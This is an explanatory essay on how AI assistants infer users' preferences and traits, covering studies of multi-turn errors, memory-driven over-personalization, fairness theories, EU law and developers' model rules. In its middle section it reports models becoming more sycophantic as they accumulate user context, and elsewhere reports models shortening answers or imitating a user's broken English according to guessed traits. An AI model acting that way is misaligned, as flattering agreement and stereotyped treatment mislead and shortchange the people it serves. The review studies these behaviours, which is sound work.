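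Linear probes could read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions of Gemma, more accurately from the one trained on Bayesian guesses. The version trained on right answers held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. When Tsvilodub and colleagues transplanted the better estimates into it, its recommendations improved but were still worse than the other version's. Training on the uncertain Bayesian guesses therefore improved both the user model and how well Gemma used it.

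### Updating too little or too much

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters, a measure of size. The simplest task was to watch a coin and estimate how likely the next flip was to be heads. If every bias is equally likely at first, the best estimate is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After three heads in four flips, this formula gives 4/6, or 67 percent, instead of the observed 75 percent. This is another case of shrinkage, with a prior worth two imaginary flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent even as the flips accumulated. Larger models distinguished the coins better but often went too far, giving estimates near 0 or 100 percent that the evidence did not justify. A larger model may therefore move away from a wrong prior sooner but then become overconfident in its new estimate.

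In another task, the models saw one person's film ratings, classified the person as one of four types of viewer, and predicted their rating for a new film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predicted ratings did not reliably improve. Qiu and colleagues had found something similar with flights. Asking a model to rate the user's preferences, for example for price on a scale from 1 to 5, and calculating the best flight from its replies generally gave better results than asking it for a recommendation directly. A language model can apparently infer something about a person but not use it when making a prediction or recommendation.

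Both studies used fairly old models, and neither shows how well the leading assistants of late 2026 update. The flight task was also unusually informative, because the user always revealed the best of the three options, whatever the assistant had recommended, and never changed their mind.

### Sticking with the first assumption

In conversation, people reveal what they want a little at a time, and the assistant usually answers before they have finished. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete requests into pieces. One request was a school arithmetic problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then supplies the numbers over the next few messages.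 If the melting is mentioned last, a model that has already answered "three hours" has assumed that nothing melts, and must drop that assumption to reach the right answer, five hours.

Across 15 models and six kinds of task, splitting a request across several messages lowered performance by 39 percent on average. Putting all the pieces into a single message lowered it by only about 5 percent, so the rewording was not the main cause. Performance dropped even in two-message conversations. Laban and colleagues found that the models filled gaps with assumptions, offered complete solutions too early and then relied too heavily on them.

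In one version of the test, the user ended by restating every piece of the request. GPT-4o then succeeded 77 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent when it received the same list with no conversation before it. It had all the information in both cases, so forgetting earlier messages cannot explain the difference. The earlier exchange, including the model's own mistaken attempts, must have lowered its success rate.

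Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. The best runs were only 16 percent worse than with complete requests, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Two people with the same needs may therefore get very different help, depending on which assumption the assistant makes first.

Newer models do better at some tasks, but the problem remains. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user twice adds a detail, twice revises one (a restaurant in Brooklyn, say, instead of anywhere in New York) and twice moves to a related task. On school mathematics, GPT 5.5 was right 99 percent of the time when it got the final request alone and 80.5 percent when it had to follow the conversation. Its success at fixing software fell only from 86 to 80 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 86 to 84. (Some other models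 scored zero on the software tasks, but that says little about how well they followed the user, because several easily used up their allowance of actions.)

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, gave models a correct statement of what the user finally wanted. This helped, but the models still did worse than when they received the task in a single message. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found that the quality of ten models' answers fell by 11.7 percent on average when the question arrived in pieces, even when the models could search a collection of documents.

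These experiments test only one part of a user model, the guess about what the user wants. They don't measure guesses about traits such as schooling or gender. Mistaken guesses about these traits may well be harder to correct, because a user who wants 60 snowballs will eventually say so, but few people ever tell an assistant that they understand milligrams. Even when a user has stated their identity, some models give more weight to stereotypical hobbies.

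Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, defend models' early guesses as rational. They argue that training rewards models for being helpful, so models answer for a typical user instead of asking many questions. They also argue that bigger models cannot solve the problem, because the information the user leaves out is not in the conversation. This explains well why the first answer is wrong, but less well why the last one is, because by then the simulated users had supplied everything. Liu and colleagues also identify a plausible reason for the later error. The simulated users never objected to a wrong assumption but went on to the next detail, and models often take that as agreement.

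### How an answer creates its own evidence

A wrong guess about a user can seem confirmed when the system misreads silence as agreement. It can also seem confirmed when simple answers lead the user to ask simple follow-up questions, as when Dana gets a beginner's warning about taking too many tablets and asks how many is too many.

The following numbers are invented. An assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a user is a novice, and it watches for simple follow-up questions:

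| | Novices who ask a simple follow-up | Experts who ask a simple follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| After a technical answer | 80% | 20% |
| After a simple answer | 90% | 70% |

The assistant gives two simple answers and gets two simple follow-ups. If it allows for the effect of its own answers, and the two follow-ups are independent evidence, the odds that the user is a novice become

(60 / 40) × (90 / 70)² = 2.5

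or a 71 percent chance. If it treats the questions as though they had followed technical answers, the odds become

(60 / 40) × (80 / 20)² = 24

or a 96 percent chance. Yet 49 percent of experts would have asked two simple questions after those answers. About half of them would now face an assistant that is almost certain they are beginners.

One simple question after one technical answer would have justified raising the chance that the user was a novice to 86 percent. But simple answers make novices and experts behave alike, so even the careful assistant learns less from each message when it gives them. It can keep misjudging Dana for a long time without making any arithmetic errors.

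Recommender systems can have the same problem. If a film service predicts that a new user likes thrillers, it will mostly show her thrillers. When she watches one because it is there, the service counts that as a success. It learns which thrillers she prefers, but little about whether she would rather have watched a comedy.

BayesBench provides some indirect evidence that taking part in a conversation changes how a model weighs evidence. Samanta and colleagues gave models accounts of social conflicts and asked whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. Models that had been talking with that person favored them more than models that only read the same evidence. In a medical task, taking part also made the models worse at judging how urgently a patient needed care. Both results suggest that an assistant's own replies can distort its reading of the user, though neither shows that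 simple answers lead to simple questions.

### What memory does to a guess

An assistant with memory can apply a mistaken guess for months, while without memory the guess disappears when the conversation ends. Memory also leads to over-personalization. On OP-Bench, the test by Hu and colleagues, adding memory lowered a model's overall score by 26.2 to 61.1 percent, and elaborate memory systems generally did worse than a simple one.

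The simple system's main advantage was keeping irrelevant details out. It was little help when a user said something false. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false factual statements, compared with 39 with the simple system and between 38 and 44 with the three elaborate ones. Some of the elaborate systems are much better at finding past facts. In a separate test of recall, GPT-4o-mini scored 78 out of 100 with the best of them and 49 with the simple one. A company that tests only recall could easily choose a system that brings up personal details far too often.

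Models also often use a preference when they should ignore it. In one example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. In the study's test, RPEval, people and models choose whether such a preference should be ignored, play a part in the answer or determine it. When the preference should have been ignored, people chose correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 28 percent for GPT-4.1, 12 percent for GPT-5 and 6 percent for the small Qwen2.5-7B. The models scored this low even though their instructions told them to judge whether each memory applied. Choosing at random would have been correct 33 percent of the time.

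The smallest model did worst in these figures, so they do not support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. With several irrelevant preferences in memory at once, people dismissed all of them 75 percent of the time, and no model did so more than 12 percent of the time.

Memory can affect a model's reasoning even when the answer looks fine. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions such as how to handle a dispute at work, with and without a statement about the user. The statements covered ten kinds of attribute, including age, job and disability, and annotators had checked that none should matter to the answer. The researchers labelled each step of the reasoning by the value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or personal experience, and compared the resulting sequences. Every kind of attribute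 changed the reasoning of every model, by roughly 0.35 to 1 standard deviation on one of the two measures, while meaningless filler in the same place made no significant difference. Statements that the user was transgender or disabled tended to cause the largest shifts. The answers often remained plausible, though people rated them as less helpful. Fang and colleagues treat the shifts as warning signs, not proof of harm, which seems right because two sound arguments can appeal to different values.

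### Does a longer acquaintance make an assistant more agreeable?

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who made an average of 90 requests each. They then gave five models personal dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and checked how often each model found no fault with the person asking. They compared answers given without context to answers given with a student's conversations or a short memory profile.

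Profiles had the largest effect on three of the models, raising agreement by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25 percent more agreeable with the full conversations but showed no significant change with profiles. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* reports that four of the five models became more agreeable. The fifth, GPT 5.1, was the newest OpenAI model in the study and did not change significantly, so the effect is not inevitable. Some of the increase also doesn't depend on information about the user, since artificial conversations unrelated to any student made Llama 15 percent more agreeable and Gemini 9 percent.

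Political explanations followed a different pattern, moving towards a student's own views only where the model could guess those views accurately. Two of the models guessed each student's views from the conversations. Students judged Claude Sonnet 4's guesses somewhat accurate for 45 percent of them, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71 percent. Here, more evidence about the user corrects the profile but also makes the mirroring worse.

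Most of this research on memory tests whether assistants use true information where it doesn't belong. RPEval and DRIFTLENS present the user's preferences and attributes, respectively, as real, and OP-Bench draws mainly on facts from long conversations. OP-Bench comes closer to testing false information in 200 of its 1,700 items, where the user claims to remember something that never happened, but there the error comes from the user rather than the assistant. Only the political part of Jain and colleagues' study compares right guesses with wrong ones. None of the four studies stores a false guess about a user and counts how many conversations pass before it disappears.

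In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos, searches and viewing history. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) warned of "over-personalization" and gave the example of a parent who appears in hundreds of photos at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that the parent loves golf, when the parent actually loves a son who plays it. More photos would strengthen the mistake, because each one supports the same wrong conclusion.

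An accompanying paper, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), lists further faults and separates the two kinds of error. Planning a holiday in Australia around coffee shops for someone who likes coffee misuses a true fact, while recommending heavy metal concerts to someone who bought tickets for a brother's birthday relies on a false one. A correct profile can also go out of date, as when Gemini suggests an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left.

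Google advises users to correct Gemini on the spot, for instance by telling it "I don't like golf". But Venkatachary also lists overlooked corrections among its faults. A user who tells Gemini they don't usually eat steak may still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

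## When is it unfair to act on a profile built from little evidence, and what rules apply?

Recommending a steakhouse to someone who rarely eats steak is a mistake, but few people would call it unfair. It is more plausible to call it unfair when Dana, the nurse with the free email address, gets a beginner's explanation after one message. The assistant estimates her score at 46 when it is actually 70, although its group averages are correct. Philosophers have offered at least four accounts of when such treatment is unfair, and these lead to different conclusions about her case.

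### Can an accurate guess be unfair?

On the simplest account, acting on a guess is unfair only if the guess is inaccurate. People are entitled to a competent reading of the evidence, and if there is little evidence, the errors that remain are nobody's fault.

"Inaccurate" could mean two things here. If it means false, the assistant treats Dana unfairly, but so does every unavoidable mistake, including one that flatters a novice. If it means badly supported, she has no complaint, because such estimates are right on average. The second reading is more sensible, and it also matches how people ordinarily think. *Differences That Make a Difference*, *Differences That Make a Difference*

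 describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking, though it also imagines an ambitious young woman who tells an employer, "Don't judge me by my group!"

A problem with this account is that accurate guesses can perpetuate an earlier injustice. Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, points out that if merit is unevenly distributed, sorting people accurately will reproduce the pattern, while sorting them more randomly would not. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* argues that if an action would compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. Suppose few people from Dana's town went to university because its schools were bad. If an assistant then gives them less detailed answers because they lack a university address, the bad schools disadvantage them again. But this reason is not always decisive, and a clear explanation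 may be just what some of Dana's neighbors need. The objection is stronger when the assistant leaves information out than when it uses simpler words.

### Errors that fall mainly on one group

On a second account, fairness depends on who bears the mistakes. The system's makers influence how the burden of being misread is spread, and they should not let it fall mainly on one group without a good reason. In the email example, experts without a university address were far more likely than those with one to get an explanation meant for novices. Dana therefore has a complaint even if the assistant handled her message as well as it could. The makers can act on this complaint because they can measure error rates even when they cannot tell which individuals they have misread.

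Equal error rates are not enough for fairness. An assistant that gave everyone the beginner's explanation would misjudge all experts equally, making Ruth worse off without helping Dana. Reich's results also show that equality on one measure often requires inequality on another.

The account also has to specify which groups count. People with free email addresses are not generally seen as a group that needs protection, though the address may be a proxy for social class. And if the assistant misread Dana only because she types tersely, as people in every group do, she has no complaint under this account.

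### What does it mean to treat someone as an individual?

Dana might reply that error rates are irrelevant, because the assistant should have judged her and not people with her kind of address. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, illustrate this complaint with Parker, a college head of admissions who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests that he belongs to a racial group with a higher crime rate.

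In 2011, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed that someone treats you as an individual if, and only if, they base the treatment on all the relevant information reasonably available to them, statistical or not. Parker fails this test if the application contained better evidence about Muhammad's character. An assistant that ignored an accurate group average would also fail it. Whether Dana has a complaint depends on what information was reasonably available. A single question about her job would have settled the matter, and it seems reasonable to ask that before answering a question about a drug dose.

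Munch and Knudsen report Benjamin Eidelson's objection that this definition treats a particular way of relating wrongly to a person as only a breach of a general duty to reason carefully. A sloppy weather forecaster breaches the same duty without disrespecting anyone. The definition could also encourage a company to search Dana's old conversations for clues, and she might mind that more than being told what a milligram is.

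Eidelson (2020) distinguishes two senses of the phrase. In the thin sense, treating people as individuals just means deciding case by case, as a town does when it tests every dog for safety instead of banning certain breeds. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on the cost of the tests and of the mistakes. The thick sense is a form of respect, and his account of it makes three claims:

- People are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous.
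- Respecting their autonomy means taking seriously the choices by which they have defined themselves, and remembering that they can still choose differently.
- It does not mean giving up statistics, or refusing to draw inferences from any trait.

After Dana's first message, the assistant has not yet overlooked any choice she made. If she then mentions her ward and it keeps explaining milligrams because of her email address, it is giving a group average more weight than the career she chose. This verdict seems right, but it doesn't help the many people who leave before saying anything about themselves.

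Eidelson adds that social conventions can make an act disrespectful even if nothing else is wrong with it, as with a raised middle finger. When Claude 3 Opus imitated Alexei's broken English, the imitation was disrespectful in this way, although the answer was correct.

Munch and Knudsen doubt that autonomy is the right idea, because locking someone up without cause violates their autonomy but need not ignore their individuality. They suggest instead that people have a claim to be treated as agents, with attention to their beliefs, desires and intentions. On that view, too, Dana's complaint gets stronger once she has told the assistant something about herself.

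A more general objection is that all inference about people relies on generalizations. Liu and Liang (2020), in *What It Means to Respect Individuality*, consider someone who calls another person "sweetie". This looks like personal evidence that the two are a couple, but only because people who are not couples seldom talk that way. Likewise, an assistant can rely on the statement "I'm a nurse" only because most people who say so are telling the truth. An assistant banned from generalizing could not interpret any message. The objection is a reason to reject such a ban, but not Eidelson's account, which allows generalizations as long as they do not replace what people reveal through their own choices.

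Renée Jorgensen, writing about police risk predictions, argues instead that people must be able to anticipate which facts will count against them and deliberately avoid those facts. Dana could hardly have known that a free email address would make her look ignorant. But an assistant's explanation differs from a police investigation, and if a company published the cues that make someone look like a nurse, anyone could copy them.

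### Can a guess wrong someone by itself?

So far the complaint has been about how the assistant treats Dana, but *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2018) argues that one person can wrong another just by what she believes about him. In the paper's main example, a man with a long history of drinking has been sober for eight months. He comes home from a reception with another guest's wine on his sleeve, and his wife concludes that he has been drinking. Even if she apologized for not checking first, or for the look on her face, he would still be hurt if she went on believing it.

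In another of their examples, a member of an elite Washington club mistook John Hope Franklin, a Black fellow member, for one of the staff. Nearly all the members were white and nearly all the staff were Black, so the member had good statistical evidence. Basu and Schroeder think a belief cannot wrong someone if it meets every standard of rational belief. They conclude that a belief needs more evidence when it could wrong someone, a view known as moral encroachment. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, treats moral encroachment as separate from the idea that beliefs matter morally because they are part of what relationships consist of.

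Under moral encroachment, an assistant could assume on slight evidence that Dana likes thrillers, but not that she knows little about medicine. The idea about relationships fits her case less well, because it is doubtful that an assistant has beliefs in the relevant sense, and her relationship with it is unlike a marriage.

*There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, by Enoch and Spectre, changes the drinking example so that the partner never quite believes he is drinking. Her confidence only rises from 10 to 80 percent. He would have much the same grievance, but a higher standard for belief does not rule out a change in confidence, and it is hard to argue that she should ignore relevant evidence. This objection is especially strong for assistants, because their guesses are often best described as degrees of confidence. Enoch and Spectre think any real wrong lies in something connected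 to the belief, such as failing to look for more evidence, rather than in the belief itself.

Moral stakes can also affect what an assistant does without changing what it concludes. Let p be the chance that the user is a novice, a the harm of giving an expert a simple answer, and b the harm of giving a novice a technical one. The simple answer does less expected harm when

p × b > (1 − p) × a, or p > a / (a + b)

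Among the people whom the system puts at 46, p is about 0.62. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5 and Dana gets the simple answer. If talking down to an expert is twice as bad as confusing a novice, the threshold is 0.67 and she gets the technical answer, even though the estimate of her is the same. With paracetamol, confusing a novice may well be worse, since an overdose can destroy the liver. That would justify plain language, but the answer should still include the number Dana asked for.

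After her first message, Dana therefore has at most a weak complaint against the assistant, though its makers may owe her group a better system. Her complaint becomes strong if she says she is a nurse and the assistant carries on as before, because its guess is then badly supported and ignores both the available evidence and what she has said about herself.

### Which inferences do users accept?

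To find out how people feel about such guesses, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users in the United States and showed the evidence for each inference. The participants rated 215 inferences in May 2026 or earlier. They were mostly curious and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

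Participants rated 77 percent of the inferences as accurate. They chose half of the inferences, and the tool chose the rest for their sensitivity, so this figure does not measure the tool's overall accuracy. Of the 166 inferences rated accurate, participants thought 23 were not useful for the system to have. One woman accepted an inference about how she plans things but could not see why ChatGPT would need it.

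Surprise affected people's comfort as much as intrusiveness did. Inferences that people found intrusive but expected had an average comfort rating of 3.17, while those they found both intrusive and surprising averaged 1.74. Users may therefore object most to inferences they would not have thought to check.

Several participants objected to conclusions drawn from too little evidence. One complained that the tool had treated a single request as a habit: "I only asked you one time." Another had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about that participant. These complaints fit Lippert-Rasmussen's and Eidelson's accounts better than the account about group error rates, because people can't see a group's error rate in their own history.

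Participants' comfort also depended on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 for ChatGPT's own use in improving conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. The sample was small and unusually familiar with AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, not from OpenAI. Comfort also doesn't establish fairness, since Dana might be comfortable with a simple answer because she does not know that Ruth got a better one.

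### How far does the law reach?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, which can include opinions. In the *Nowak* case (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. The memory note "has little medical knowledge" on Dana's account would almost certainly be personal data too.

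Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose they serve, and Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. These rules work better against false facts than against sound probabilities. Dana could use both articles against the note, but if it read "probably has little medical knowledge", the company could reply that this is true of people like her. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities (2018) discuss a similar case, in which a medical practice's software puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The profile is not necessarily inaccurate if the patient never becomes ill, though she may add a statement of her own.

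A guess that exists only in a model's internal activity is even harder to challenge. It may count as personal data while the model writes its answer, but Dana has no entry to inspect or correct.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorization and explicit consent. An assistant's answer is automated, but an unwanted explanation of milligrams affects a user far less than a refused loan. Withholding a schedule for coming off a drug is closer to a loan refusal in its effect. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In a February 2025 ruling involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people subject to automated decisions can demand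 an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the law gives people too little control over what companies infer about them. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used in important decisions. A company would have to show in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

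Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Opinions Can Be Incorrect (In Our Opinion)!*, argued against the narrower reading of existing law, saying that the accuracy principle already applies to opinions. If they are right, part of the proposed protection already exists, though a company would not have to justify its inferences in advance. Even the proposed right probably would not cover Dana's first answer, because the decision is too minor. It would be more applicable if an assistant stored the guess and used it to limit the medical information she could get.

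Recent EU changes do little for her. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behavior in ways likely to cause significant harm. Talking down to someone is well below that threshold. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus" that would narrow the definition of personal data in some cases and rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It includes no right to reasonable inferences.

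American law is stricter in principle about some group statistics. Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, notes that the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let generalizations about groups justify otherwise illegal discrimination. Yet she finds such practices widespread, including diagnostic formulas that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for others with the same symptoms. The principle would matter if an assistant relied on race or sex, but it does not protect people whom an assistant judges by their use of a free email address.

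### What do Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models?

Developers' rules cover everyday cases that the law mostly does not. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should by default treat users as relatively trusted adult members of the public. Claude should adjust if there are signs that a user is a minor, but it should not assume a user's age from indirect or inconclusive evidence. Anthropic also warns against needless caveats, unrequested lectures and assuming bad intent on little evidence.

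Because Claude usually cannot verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best response for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the danger is so great, but it can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would give them little help. Claude is still reasoning about a group, but one defined by the message its members sent rather than by their age or race. This approach works better for judging intent than competence, since one answer may not serve both an expert and a novice.

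OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed a similar presumption, "Assume best intentions from the user or developer," among the default behaviors for its models, along with asking clarifying questions when necessary. The early 2025 version, whose headings appear in thezvi's post *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, also included an instruction to state assumptions. This was only a guideline, the lowest of the five levels of authority described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The latest update in those notes, from August 18, 2026, clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added guidance on relationships with teenagers.

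The two companies differ most clearly on age. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, and ChatGPT defaults to its teen version when its age prediction is uncertain. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, so Claude can more easily assume that a user is an adult. OpenAI's approach protects more teenagers who hide their age, but it also mistakes more adults for teenagers.

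Both companies leave judgments about a user's ability mostly to the model. Neither sets a level of confidence the model must reach before it simplifies an answer or leaves something out. Anthropic's constitution gives an example close to Dana's case, in which Claude might allow more latitude on maximum medication doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people can pretend to be one. A nurse who asks about paracetamol in the same words as everyone else has given Claude no such evidence.

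## What reduces the errors, and at what cost?

An assistant that can't tell whether Dana is a nurse can guess, ask her, or write an answer that works for both novices and experts. The best choice depends on how unsure it is, how much a mismatched answer would harm her, and how much she would mind a question.

### Guess, ask or write for everyone

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a user is a novice. An answer at the right level is worth 1. A novice's answer is worth 0.5 to an expert, who can skim it for the useful part, and an expert's answer is worth 0.2 to a novice, who may not understand it. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others. The two possible guesses have expected values of

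guess "novice": 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80

guess "expert": 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52

A question that settled the matter would let the assistant give every user a matched answer, worth 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if the user's time and patience spent on the question are worth less than 0.20.

The assistant could also write a layered answer. For paracetamol, the answer might start with the daily maximum in both tablets and milligrams, then explain in plain words how to space the doses, and end with the conditions that lower the limit, such as liver disease. If a layered answer is worth 0.85 to both kinds of user, it is better than guessing, and asking a question is now worthwhile only if it reduces the value of the exchange by less than 0.15.

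Layering also shifts some of the harm caused by uncertainty from experts to novices. Guessing "novice" harms only experts. Compared with that guess, the layered answer loses each novice 0.15, because they have to read past some details, and gains each expert 0.35.

An assistant should still guess the user's level when it is sure enough. If p is the chance that the user is a novice, the guess "novice" is worth 0.5 + 0.5p and the guess "expert" is worth 1 − 0.8p, so the layered answer is better than both when p is between about 0.19 and 0.70. In the email address example, 62 percent of the people the system rates like Dana after one message are novices, so she would get the layered answer. Ruth's expected estimate is 62, and about 19 percent of people with a university address and that estimate are novices, so she would be on the borderline between the layered answer and the technical one.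 Dana would have a little more to read than Ruth but would get the same facts.

Few questions settle the user's level completely. Suppose the reply points to the right level 80 percent of the time, which is within the range that PASSING's questions achieved with simulated users and role-players. An assistant that followed the reply would score 0.864 on average, only 0.064 more than by guessing. It would do better to give the layered answer whenever the reply suggests an expert, because there is still a 27 percent chance that the user is a novice, and the layered answer scores 0.85 on average, compared with 0.78 for the technical one. This would raise the overall average to 0.894, but that is only 0.044 more than giving everyone the layered answer without asking.

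The case for layering depends heavily on the 0.85 figure. If the extra length lowered the value to 0.75, guessing would be better. Some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, can't be layered at all. An answer meant for everyone can also end up bland, giving no figure and telling the reader to see a doctor, which helps neither Dana nor a novice. A default that seems neutral may suit one group best, as with the university lists that closely resembled those for white students.

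### What is a question worth?

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language-model agents a way to do this calculation themselves. The agent first estimates how likely each possible user intention is. It then considers several questions with a limited set of replies, such as yes or no. For each question, it predicts how likely each reply is and re-estimates the intentions as though it had received that reply. The value of the question is

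sum over replies of (chance of the reply × value of the best action after it) − value of the best action now

In the example above, a question that removed all uncertainty would have a value of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The agent subtracts a fixed penalty from each question's value and asks the highest-scoring question if its score is above zero. Otherwise it acts. Because it looks only one question ahead, it can overlook a question that is useful only in combination with another.

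Dong and colleagues compared this method with four others: asking no questions, asking a fixed number, telling the model to ask when unsure, and asking until its stated confidence passes a threshold. The tasks were guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, recommending a flight, and shopping from a vague request. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

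Telling a model to ask when unsure worked poorly. GPT-4.1 asked about 18 questions to identify an animal and was right 68 percent of the time, but it asked only six to diagnose a patient and was right 53 percent of the time. When it calculated the value of each question, with a penalty of 0.05 points per question, it asked about 11 questions for animals and was right 74 percent of the time. For patients, it asked about eight and was right 78 percent of the time. For flights, it needed an average of 1.5 questions to do as well as it did with a fixed four.

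Two examples show why stakes matter. In the diagnosis task, the confidence method stopped after nine questions with a wrong answer at 90 percent confidence, while the new method continued to the thirteenth question and got the diagnosis right. In the animal game, the new method stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, at only 55 percent confidence. The confidence method asked nine more questions to reach the same answer.

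The advantage disappears when questions are expensive. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's combined score for animals and diseases, after subtracting the cost of its questions:

| Cost per question | Best of the other methods | Value of Information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At the highest cost, the agent would have done better by asking no questions. It apparently overestimated how much its questions would help, perhaps because its probabilities were unreliable. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

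Dong and colleagues say their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In their tables, an alternative scored higher in five conditions, though three of those differences were small. The comparison also favors the alternatives, because the researchers picked the best setting for each one after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose in advance.

The weakest part of the method is the penalty it assigns to each question. The researchers chose this penalty rather than measuring users' patience, and it is the same for the tenth question as for the first. Real users probably get more annoyed with each question, and someone who planned to send two messages may leave. A sensible assistant would save its questions for requests where a mistake matters. If every value in the nurse example were ten times larger, a question would be worth up to 2 instead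 of 0.2, but it wouldn't annoy Dana any more.

### Asking for less

Asking a question can also collect more personal data than guessing. An assistant that asks Dana whether she is a nurse learns her occupation and may store her reply. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that useful questions may ask for sensitive information, such as symptoms, and say users should be able to decline. In an extreme case, the adults whom ChatGPT mistook for teenagers had to submit a selfie or an identity document to correct the guess.

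Often the assistant needs to know only what kind of answer the user wants. It can ask "Just the limit, or the reasons too?" without learning anything about Dana's job, and the question also works for a nurse who wants the plain version after a long shift. The drawback is that people don't always know what they need. A novice may ask for just the limit without realizing that a cold remedy she is taking also contains paracetamol, so every version of the answer should include warnings of that kind.

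### Showing users the guess

An assistant could show its guess and let the user change it instead of asking. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard, TalkTuner, that sits beside an ordinary chat window. As the conversation proceeds, linear probes read the model's internal activity, and the dashboard displays the user's most likely age group, gender, education level and social status, each with a confidence percentage. Every entry starts as "unknown". If the model takes a man for a woman, he can click an arrow to set "male" to 100 percent. TalkTuner then steers the model towards that value and generates a new answer.

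Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan, using an ordinary chat window for one task, a read-only dashboard for another, and the full dashboard for the third. After six turns of conversation, the model's guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Several participants were surprised that the model was so accurate.

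All 19 participants were adults with degrees, and 11 were women. A program that labeled everyone a college-educated woman aged 18 to 64 would have been right at least 82 percent of the time. Averaged over all turns, the actual guesses were 59 percent accurate for women and 70 percent for men, though with so few participants the difference could be due to chance.

Even a wrong display could be useful, because it often explained the model's answers. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses could see from the display that the model had classified him as a woman. He would have welcomed conventional advice for men and didn't want an answer free of stereotypes. Chen and colleagues conclude that some users need control over such assumptions more than they need a system that makes none.

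Participants also used the controls to see what other people would be told, and nearly half identified biased answers. When one participant set his social status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day Maldives trip he had asked for to eight days. Three participants found that answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. One woman said it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". A dashboard can reveal this unequal treatment, but she still has to choose between an accurate profile and a better answer.

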